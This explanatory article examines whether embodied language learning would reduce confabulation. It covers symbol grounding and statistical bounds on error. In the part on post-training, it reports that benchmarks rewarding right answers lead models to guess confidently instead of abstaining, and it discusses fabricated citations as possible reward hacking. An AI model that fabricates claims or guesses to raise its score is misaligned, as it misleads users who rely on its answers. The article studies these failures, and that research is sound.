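# Why language learned from embodied experience might avoid the confabulation of text-trained language models

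## The claim and the terms it depends on

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict written text and can answer questions, summarise documents or hold a conversation. Language models sometimes produce fluent, confident-sounding falsehoods, such as a reference to a nonexistent article. One proposed explanation is that a language model connects words only to other words, because it never saw, touched or used the things they refer to. If so, a system that learned language through a body, roughly as a child does, should produce fewer such falsehoods. Cognitive scientists, roboticists and philosophers have defended different parts of this argument, which grew out of an older dispute about how symbols get their meaning.

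Suppose someone asks two systems whether there is a red mug in the kitchen, and there is none. The first system is a text-trained model, meaning a language model whose knowledge comes from predicting written text, whatever further training followed. It has no camera and no record of this kitchen, but it answers, "Yes, there's a red mug on the shelf next to the sink." The second is a household robot, which goes to the kitchen, looks along the shelf, opens the cupboard and answers, "No, only a blue one." The robot is also an embodied learner, meaning a system that learned its language while perceiving and acting through a body in a physical or simulated world. It learned "red" and "mug" from mugs it saw and lifted.

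The robot then has two advantages. It can check this kitchen, and it learned its words by handling real mugs. A camera would let the text-trained model check the kitchen too, but wouldn't change how it learned its words. The argument for embodied learning works only if the way a system learns its words also matters.

### What counts as a confabulation

The text-trained model's answer is a confabulation, which is a fluent, specific and false statement that a speaker produces without adequate evidence and without intent to deceive. If the model had answered "I can't see your kitchen", it would have abstained. If a red mug had happened to be on the shelf, the answer would have been a lucky guess, because the model would have had no more evidence for it. Evidence can also be testimony, meaning what other people have written. A text-trained model relies on testimony when it gives the boiling point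 of water, and many texts support that answer, but none supports a claim about this particular shelf.

The robot can be wrong about the mug in several ways without confabulating. If it sees a red bowl in poor light and reports a mug, it has misperceived the evidence it had. If it saw a red mug at breakfast and somebody has since removed it, its answer is outdated. If it found a mug but denies this to mislead the person asking, it is lying. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, call a model misinformed rather than confabulating when it repeats an error from its training data. But the robot does confabulate if it stays in the hall and answers "yes" because people usually write about kitchens as having mugs in them. Such an expectation, learned from text, is a language prior, and a robot whose language came from text can have one too.

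Researchers define "confabulation" differently. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change the answer. In their example, a model given the same instructions names the correct target of the drug sotorasib on one run and a wrong one on another. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use nearly the reverse definition. They call a confident error a confabulation only if rephrasing the question and varying the model's settings never produce either the right answer or an admission of uncertainty. If some variation corrects the error, they call it a "semantic illusion". The wrong answer about sotorasib would therefore not count as a confabulation under their definition.

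Kim and colleagues also count some errors that occur because a model's training data ended too early. Under the definition by evidence, a model is confabulating if it invents the score of a final played after its training ended, but is only out of date if it names last year's champion as the current one.

These differences affect what a published error rate measures. Kim and colleagues examined text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error, and most reported a single error rate without separating confident mistakes from answers that admit doubt. That separation is essential in the red mug example because neither "I don't know" nor "on the shelf next to the sink" is the right answer, but only the second is misleading.

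"Hallucination" is still the more common word. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry it means a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They find "confabulation" more accurate because it means producing false details without recognising that they are false, though they concede that the word is less familiar and less evocative. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the term is more sensitive towards people with mental health disorders, but also notes that both words are psychiatric analogies that make a program sound like a person.

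The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad also prefers "confabulation". In *What Xenophanes told Xenocrates*, a blog post made up partly of conversations with chatbots, he stresses that neurological patients who confabulate feel something, unlike language models. De Boer and colleagues limit the comparison to observable behaviour. They hold that people and models both fill gaps with coherent material, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

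### The symbol grounding problem

The best-known statement of the idea that words need a connection to something other than words is Harnad's 1990 article *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Harnad asked how the meaning of symbols could belong to a system itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared a system that has only symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, and the learner never reaches anything that settles what any of them mean. Someone who already speaks another language might conceivably succeed, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on experience of the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language would have neither, and Harnad thought this was closer to the position of a purely symbolic machine.

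Harnad's proposed solution starts from the senses. A system first forms internal copies of what reaches its sensory surfaces, which let it compare one horse with another. It then learns to pick out the features that reliably separate horses from donkeys and other things it might confuse with them, and it attaches the name "horse" to that category. It can then combine such names to describe further categories. Grounding in this sense is a connection between words and what they are about that does not depend only on other words. Not every word needs its own direct connection, since a robot that has grounded "red" and "mug" separately could understand "red mug" before it encounters one.

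Applying this problem to language models takes a further step. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Harnad aimed it only at symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols by explicit rules. Today's language models are neural networks, which Harnad hoped would form part of the solution, but his networks were to learn from sensory input rather than text. The problem also concerns meaning, while confabulation concerns truth and evidence. A person who understands "red mug" can still say, with no grounds, that there is one in the kitchen.

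### Kinds of experience a learner can have

Learners can have more or less experience of the world beyond text. *Embodied Language Learning* (Amin and Rayz, 2024) uses a scale that Bisk and colleagues proposed in 2020, which runs from a small body of text through the internet, perception and embodiment to social life. For questions about confabulation, it helps to divide the middle of that scale more finely, by what the learner can observe and what it can change.

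Text alone gives a model only testimony. The model can learn that mugs hold coffee, that they break when dropped and that people keep them near the sink. It can absorb far more such statements than any person could read, but none of them is an observation of the mug being discussed.

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Its training connects "red mug" with how red mugs look, and a photograph of the kitchen then gives it evidence about the shelf. But the model does not choose what it sees. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, call such training passive because other people select and curate the data. Amin and Rayz cite studies of infants which suggest that perception alone is not enough for learning language, and that a child cannot learn it from a television.

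Interaction with software or a text world adds consequences. In a text adventure game, the learner types "open cupboard" and reads what the cupboard contains. This is a closed loop because the learner's action changes what it observes next, so it can check its expectation against the result. If it expected a mug and finds plates, it can learn from the difference, which is called a prediction error. The learner can thus come to use words to predict and control what happens in its environment, which is known as functional grounding. It can do this without seeing a cupboard, since the environment may itself consist of text.

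A simulated body adds space, movement and sensation. Researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) built a virtual robot with wheels and an arm (OIST, *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, 2026). The robot sees colour and depth, senses the movement of its own limbs and feels touch. One voice gives it commands such as "watch magenta pillar" and another narrates what it does, so it receives words together with its own actions and their results. However, a simulation contains only what its designers put into it. Amin and Rayz note that simulators usually simplify their physics and most leave out sound or touch.

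A physical body meets the world without that filter and can learn properties that a picture does not show. In an example from Amin and Rayz, lifting an opaque container gives meaning to the word "empty". Pezzulo and colleagues use the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". To carry it out, a robot needs what they call a world model, which represents the hidden state of its surroundings and predicts how its actions will change that state. The robot has to anticipate where the cup is, how the cup will behave when gripped and what will happen if it grips too tightly.

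A system can have a body without having learned language through it. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected a vision-language model, GPT Astra, to a humanoid robot and set it to work in a kitchen it had never seen. Without any training specific to that kitchen, the robot tidied up and fetched medicine that was out of view by consulting images it had stored earlier. Such a robot could go and look for the red mug, but its words came from the model's earlier training. Pezzulo and colleagues describe the same order of learning, with language before action, in many vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models trained further to output robot movements. Developers build several of these on top of a finished language model, whereas Pezzulo and colleagues argue that in people, language builds on existing knowledge of the world.

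### The argument in four steps

The case for embodied learning is seldom set out in full. Put together from the claims that different authors make, it runs as follows:

1. Text-trained models lack a connection between their words and the world.
2. That lack causes them to confabulate.
3. Learning language through a body supplies the connection.
4. Therefore embodied learners would confabulate less than text-trained models do.

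The first premise applies Harnad's dictionary argument to language models. Its opponents reply that people wrote the text these models learn from. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that human authors have grounded words and use them systematically to communicate about a shared world, so the patterns in their writing mirror the structure of that world. On this account, language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. The two sides disagree about whether a connection to the world through other people's experience is good enough.

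*Bridging Brains and Machines* states the second premise almost outright.

That 2025 paper on neuroscience and AI says language models lack grounding, which "can lead to errors or hallucinations". "Can lead to" is weaker than "causes", and other causes are possible, including the statistical pressures of training. De Boer and colleagues describe language models as predicting the next word "without grounding", but they also list missing information, vague prompts and multi-step reasoning among the conditions under which ChatGPT confabulates. If ungrounded words are one cause among several, grounding them would prevent only some of the false statements.

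Amin and Rayz defend the third premise, calling embodied learning crucial for connecting language to the world. But a robot's sensors may not provide the right sort of connection. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* accepts that cameras and robots may give a system partial grounding of its own, but objects that even a robot processes digital representations of sensor data and lacks the experiential access people have. For confabulation, the practical issue is whether the sensor data can correct what the robot would otherwise have said about the mug.

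The conclusion appears most explicitly in work on internal embodiment, a system's continuous modelling of its own internal state. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from external embodiment, which is interaction with the surrounding world. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, reports the team's view that internal embodiment would help AI systems defer an answer or seek more information where they now make a confident wrong guess. Marco Iacoboni, a senior author of the paper, explains in UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* that without internal costs, a system "has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors".

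The argument has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a body is necessary, and no system without one could confabulate as little as an embodied learner, no matter how much text or how many images it learned from. A single disembodied system that matched an embodied learner on the same questions would refute this version. In the weak version, a body helps, perhaps only with some subjects, and other methods might help as much or more. *Embodied Cognition* (Dove, 2021) surveys a wider research programme with a similar division. Its members hold that the body and its interactions with the environment either "constitute or contribute to" cognition.

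Kadambi and colleagues' proposal does not depend on the strong version of the claim. UCLA Health describes internal signals that would track states such as uncertainty, processing load and confidence, and would not have to copy human biology. A text-trained model with such signals might decline to answer the question about the red mug even if it had never held a mug.

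## How text-trained models come to state falsehoods

According to the argument for embodied learning, text-trained models confabulate because their words have no connection to the world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains confabulation without appealing to grounding. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) revises their argument for the journal *Nature*.

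Their account follows the two stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, and so learns to produce plausible statements even about things the text gave it no information on. During post-training, developers adjust the model to follow instructions and make fewer mistakes, but they usually measure progress with tests that reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the birthday of its first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, as an example. Kalai and his co-authors asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn.

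### From classifying statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues first consider sorting statements into valid ones and errors, which looks easier than writing valid ones. Half of the statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are random errors, such as "There are 3 L's in SPELL". Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The procedure accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The misclassification rate is the share of statements it sorts wrongly.

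The main theorem connects this rate with the share of errors among the statements that the model generates:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Generating valid statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them. When the two correction terms are small, a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will produce false ones at a rate at least roughly twice its misclassification rate.

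In the first correction, |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of errors. This correction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the correction is about 0.005.

The second correction, δ, measures a form of miscalibration. Calibration usually means that a system's confidence matches how often it is right. Here it means that the statements the model rates above the cut-off, taken together, appear as often in its output as in the source of its training text. δ is the gap between those two frequencies.

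The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a classifier can make. If it accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|. Each error makes up only half of 1/|E| of the sorting task, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there. If the classifier rejects a valid statement, the model has given that statement a probability below the cut-off. A calibrated model must still give all the statements below the cut-off, taken together, as much probability as they have in the source of its text. The true ones can take up only a little of it, because they are few and each has a low probability, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

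A model can avoid errors despite the bound if its δ is large. One that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats sentences from an error-free training text. Both have a large δ because neither reproduces the distribution of the text. The second, for instance, gives no probability to true statements missing from that text. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities of the more likely statements up or down would reduce the loss, which training minimises. They also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

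### Facts that follow no pattern

Predicting how often a model will err requires knowing which statements it cannot classify. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other facts about them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call facts like the birthday arbitrary and contrast them with systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, which follow from rules. Another of their arbitrary facts is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn that "sandwich" often follows "tuna", but if it made up sentences like this one, most would be false.

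Alan Turing devised a method that can estimate the share of arbitrary facts a model has never read. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. Deleting one of the 1,000 at random has a 20% chance of removing that person's birthday from the text entirely. The next statement from the same source is in much the same position as the deleted one, so it has about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday the text doesn't contain.

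For these new people, the model can do no better than toss a coin when it classifies a date as right or wrong. They therefore add half of 20%, or 10%, to the misclassification rate, and the factor of 2 in the theorem turns this back into 20%. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. In full, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

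error rate ≥ single-occurrence rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. With a billion examples, the term containing N is about 0.005, and the bound for a perfectly calibrated model falls only from 20% to about 19%. With a million examples, that term is about 0.12, and the bound is much weaker.

The model may have memorised every birthday that the training text mentions only once. The number of these birthdays serves only to estimate how many other birthdays the model never read. The calculation assumes that people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them.

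Kalai and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact. A calibrated model could memorise every birthday in its training text and pick a random date for everyone else. Its error rate would be close to the single-occurrence rate, apart from the one guess in 365 that is right by luck. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not remove the problem, because a calibrated model abstains only as often as abstentions appear in that text.

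The bound does not explain all false statements. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, as expected, because every capital appears many times in the training text. But they have often invented books and articles, even though the titles of real ones also tend to appear many times, on personal web pages, in CVs and in library indexes. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical need for a model to invent references. They suggested limited capacity as one possible cause, because a network has to store many other kinds of information in the same parameters. Kalai and colleagues similarly noted in 2026 that a network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text.

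More data would not obviously fix letter counting either. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. It receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that first spells the word out, counts correctly. Models also repeat errors from their training text, which makes them misinformed in the sense described earlier.

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experimental test of the bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As they raised the share of facts that occurred only once from 0% to 100%, the share of generated facts that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows a figure below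 100% because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality strictly, so their results support the direction of the relationship more than its exact size.

They then fine-tuned language models on invented biographies. Towards the end of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times to make one model, T5-Small, overconfident about them. Its rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. This fits the theory that a less calibrated model can make fewer errors. However, late repetition had the opposite effect in two GPT-2 models, and repeating examples early in training worked better for them. All of these models were small by current standards, and the facts in the biographies were unusually uniform.

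### Why later training does not remove the guesses

Most people use models that have been through post-training, which can reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests counteract this by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, whereas abstaining earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain.

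Now suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. The same guess earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, and abstaining still earns 0. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes it worthwhile to answer only if the chance of being right is above t, which Kalai and colleagues call the confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

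| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Average score of a guess with a 0.3 chance | Average score of a guess with a 0.8 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give that response less credit than an answer that contains factual errors.

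The 2026 version shows how much the marking can matter. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8% of the time. GPT-5-mini was right 16.0% of the time and wrong only 20.8%, because it declined to answer most of the questions. Right-or-wrong marking puts o4-mini ahead, even though it made more than three times as many errors. With an added note that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything. It was then right 21.8% of the time, slightly more often than o4-mini, but its error rate more than tripled to 76.7%. The note changed neither its training nor any connection between its words and the world.

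Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question included an explicit penalty for errors, the safeguard raised the score. This shows that common tests discourage caution, but not that they caused any particular model to confabulate.

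Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate rewarded guessing from missing knowledge as causes of fake citations. The study used 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medicine to compare open models before and after post-training. Some questions called for well-known works, some for real but obscure works, and some had no correct citation. A model is unlikely to recall an obscure work and cannot recall a nonexistent one, so missing knowledge alone should lead to similar behaviour on both. Naboulsi reasoned that rewarded guessing should lead to different behaviour, because an honest answer would look different in each case.

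The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking explicitly for citations also raised fabrication far more in post-trained models than in models without post-training, and a request for a longer answer did not explain the difference. But the increase was not concentrated in the questions where Naboulsi had predicted, before collecting any data, that fabrication would be most tempting. The study's answer to whether rewards during training cause the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models may just be better at following instructions, including an instruction to cite something. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes.

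### Errors on facts that a model can recall

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the information it needs. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, the models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately, so missing data cannot explain those errors. Hu and colleagues attribute them to associations so common in the training text that they outweigh the information in the question.

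Someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away might ask a model whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because people usually write about walking short distances, but the car has to be there to be washed. Here a language prior overrides the question, as with the robot that reports a mug without looking.

The grounding argument is more plausible for this kind of error than for unknown birthdays. A learner that had once arrived at a car wash without a car might be less likely to give this advice. But when Hu and colleagues tested four leading models on 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. None of these models learned language through a body, so differences other than embodiment can evidently prevent most of these errors.

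### Whether false statements are inevitable

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue for the much stronger claim that no model of any kind could avoid false statements. Their argument uses diagonalization. They number all computable language models and all possible questions, then define the true answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one question.

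Kalai and colleagues reply to claims that hallucination is inevitable by arguing that only base models, those fresh from pretraining, have to hallucinate. They describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

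The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In the diagonal argument, any output other than the true answer is a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". The argument therefore proves that no program can answer every question correctly, but not that a program must assert something false. It would also apply to a robot's software, so it gives no reason to expect an embodied learner to confabulate more or less than a text-trained model.

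### What a body would change

Grounding makes no difference to Kalai and Vempala's original bound. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that their framework has no "semantic notion of truth". In that framework, a statement is a fact if it belongs to the distribution that the training documents come from, regardless of what its words refer to. A model could connect the word "birthday" to real parties, cakes and ageing relatives, and the bound would still apply to birthdays missing from its data.

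The bound does not depend on next-word prediction either. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis covers any model fitted to a distribution of data, and that the data may include "multimodal inputs". Like text, images can be represented as sequences, and in principle so can a robot's records of touch and movement, which means that having a body does not by itself remove the bound.

Embodied experience could even add to the supply of arbitrary facts. Much of what a household robot observes happens only once, such as who left which mug on which shelf last Tuesday. These facts are arbitrary in the same way as Alexa Wilkins's tuna sandwich. If developers trained a model to produce typical reports from such a robot, and then asked it about a day for which it had no record, the statistics of its training would favor inventing a report.

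A camera is enough to give the model a current picture of the shelf along with the question. The presence of a red mug in the picture is then no longer arbitrary, because there is a visual pattern to learn. Kalai and Vempala similarly see no clear statistical reason for a model to misreport a document it has been given, since it could check its statement against the text.

A body can help more here because the theorem about arbitrary facts assumes a fixed set of data. It applies to any algorithm that takes N training examples and then outputs a model. The proof assumes that the model's answer about an unseen birthday is independent of the true date. If a robot is asked what is in a cupboard and opens it before answering, its answer depends on what is inside, so this step of the proof fails. If the robot also learns from what it finds, the contents become part of its data.

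A learner can check its statements without having a body. Kalai and colleagues cite 2018 work by Hanneke and others on a learner that can ask an outside judge, such as a person, whether a statement is valid. It can learn to minimize its hallucinations from a reasonable number of examples, but the method requires too much computation to be practical. A search engine similarly lets a text-trained model check claims about things people have written about. A robot, unlike a search engine, can check things nobody has written down, such as the contents of a cupboard. It cannot check a stranger's birthday this way and would have to rely on testimony.

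Being able to look also does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues observe that when a search fails to produce a confident answer, right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing. Suppose a robot is looking for a mug, the cupboard is locked, and the robot has a 0.3 chance of being right if it says the mug is inside. If its trainers follow most benchmarks and give one point for a right answer and zero otherwise, it gets 0.3 points on average for guessing and none for admitting that it could not look. Kalai and colleagues remark that people learn the value of expressing uncertainty outside school, "in the school of hard knocks". A robot would learn the same lesson only if its wrong answers had consequences and its training took them into account.

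## Tying words to perception

Unlike the statistical account of confabulation, the argument for embodied learning depends on what words refer to. It starts from the missing link between a text-trained model's words and the things they are about.

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the missing link with a story about an octopus, which Mollo and Millière retell in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages in English through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has no contact with anything on the islands, but it works out which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself.

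The octopus stands for a language model. It can put the signal for "coconut" in all the right places without any connection to coconuts. Bender and Koller expected this missing connection to show eventually. If a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would fail to give a suitable answer because it had never perceived the objects involved. Mollo and Millière doubt this, since language models often give plausible replies to such questions. In their version, the castaways may never notice that the octopus is replying. That would leave open whether its messages mean anything beyond what the castaways read into them.

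Suppose a castaway asks whether a ship is in sight from the other island. The octopus replies that one is approaching from the north, because messages like that often follow such questions. If there is no ship, the reply is a confabulation, even if the octopus understands every word. A native English speaker in a cave with no view of the sea would have no better grounds for that reply.

### Five kinds of grounding

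Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for different things. Mollo and Millière separate five:

- Referential grounding connects a word with the thing it is about, as "mug" stands for actual mugs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word with sensory and motor representations in the same system, such as how a mug looks and how it feels to grip one.
- Relational grounding connects a word with other words, such as "cup", "handle" and "coffee".
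- Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do to make sure they mean the same mug.
- Epistemic grounding connects words with a store of information, such as a shop's catalogue of mugs.

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's dictionary problem. Harnad's own solution, a form of sensorimotor grounding, links one internal representation to another. But something must make a stored image represent mugs, just as something must make the word "mug" refer to them. If the image represents mugs because it resembles them, then the resemblance provides the grounding, not the link between image and word.

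Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant called a sensorigraph, which records everything a person perceives and does from birth. A neural network then learns from the recordings of millions of people by predicting the next few seconds. It would connect "mug" with every sight, sound and movement that accompanied the word. But it would have learned as a language model does, by predicting what comes next in a record of other people's lives. Mollo and Millière accept that the network would have far more information about the world than a text-trained model and might well speak more convincingly, but they treat this as a difference of degree, because text carries information about the world too.

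Relations between words are also insufficient because many networks of words are internally consistent, and nothing inside a network shows which one fits our world. Text does reproduce some of the world's structure. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 numerical codes for some colour words, and it then produced good codes for related colours that were not among the examples. Mollo and Millière think such matches can contribute to reference but cannot establish it, because finding some mapping between two sets of things is trivial.

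### What reference requires

Mollo and Millière take two requirements for reference from philosophical theories of mental content. First, a causal link must carry information about the thing referred to, and the system must use that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but it represents fire only for something that uses it to detect fires. Second, a history of learning or selection must give the representation a function, so that it can be wrong. Some neurons in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, and if they fire where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene.

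Text-trained models have the causal connection between words and things only indirectly, through other people's use of the words. Most people have never come near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others, who may have learned it the same way. Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in this chain of testimony.

A suitable function is harder to find, because predicting the next word is a task within language. Mollo and Millière find one in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this stage of training, people rank a model's answers by criteria that include truthfulness, and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. The model thereby acquires the function of stating facts. When it says something false, it fails at that function rather than merely producing an unlikely string of words.

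By this standard, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. CLIP learned to connect words with pictures by matching images with captions, but nothing in its training gave it the function of saying how things are. SayCan, a 2022 robot system, uses a language model to break a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps. Its developers did not train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body contributes nothing to what the model's words refer to.

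An agent that Hill and colleagues trained in a simulated room in 2020 does meet the standard. It approached unfamiliar objects and received their names, as in "This is a dax". It then earned rewards for following instructions such as "pick up a dax". The agent's body mattered because the results of its actions shaped what it learned. Human feedback on a text-trained model's outputs could shape what that model learns in the same way.

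In this theory, reference does not require accuracy, and this is the feature that matters most for confabulation. Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed attack. Their reaction still represents a predator. A statement has to be about something before it can be false, so a system whose words refer can be wrong most of the time. The text-trained model's output about a red mug on the shelf may therefore refer to mugs even if no mug is there. Human feedback would not necessarily correct the error, since people can reward only what looks true to them, and a person who cannot see the kitchen cannot tell whether it contains the mug.

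### Thought without senses

A more radical objection to text-trained models is that they cannot think at all, because thinking depends on the senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against the claim that a thinker must have been able to sense at some point. The claim has a long history in philosophy, although Aristotle and Aquinas applied it only to humans and held that angels could think without senses.

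Chalmers asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental images. The classic example is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence fully formed in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and still knows that he exists. Chalmers considers him an imperfect example because he has the capacity to see and touch but isn't using it. A better example is an AI system without any senses that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes.

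A system that thinks without sensing seems conceivable. Chalmers takes this as a reason to believe it is possible, unless somebody can show that thinking has a hidden dependence on sensing. One theory is that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Another is that all thought depends on relations to the thinker's environment, which works for "water" but not for arithmetic. Chalmers replies in the same way to theories that tie all thinking to the body or to action, arguing that the evidence suggests some human thinking involves them but doesn't suggest that all possible thinking must.

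Chalmers argues from this only that a lack of senses would not prove that language models don't think. The contrast between "two" and "red" is more useful for explaining confabulation. A pure thinker could check a proof by going through it again, but it could not find out what was in a kitchen by thinking. It might also miss part of what people mean by "red".

### How much perceptual meaning text contains

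Researchers can measure some of what a text-trained model learns about "red" or "mug". Psychologists have long asked people to rate words, for example by how strongly they experience a "flower" through smell. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked for such ratings from GPT-3.5, which learned from text, and GPT-4, which learned from text and images, and compared the answers with existing human ratings of 4,442 words.

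Each word had ratings on 18 dimensions. Six concerned the senses, including interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body. Five concerned actions with different parts of the body. The other seven were not tied to a particular sense or movement, and included how pleasant a word's meaning is and how easy it is to imagine. Given the original instructions, the models replied that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers instead asked how strongly "human beings" experience each word.

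The table gives the rank correlation between the models' ratings and the human averages. A correlation of 1 means both put the words in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Rating | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the seven ratings not about a sense or movement | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the eleven sensory and motor ratings | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Pleasantness (valence) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
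| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Action with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

From text alone, GPT-3.5 learned to reproduce people's ratings of how pleasant words are, but it did poorly on ratings of how strongly words relate to vision or leg movements. This gap appeared with both concrete and abstract words. GPT-4 did better, and its gains tended to be larger for ratings more closely related to vision, as one would expect if training on images had helped. But the models also differed in ways that OpenAI had not disclosed, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of the images.

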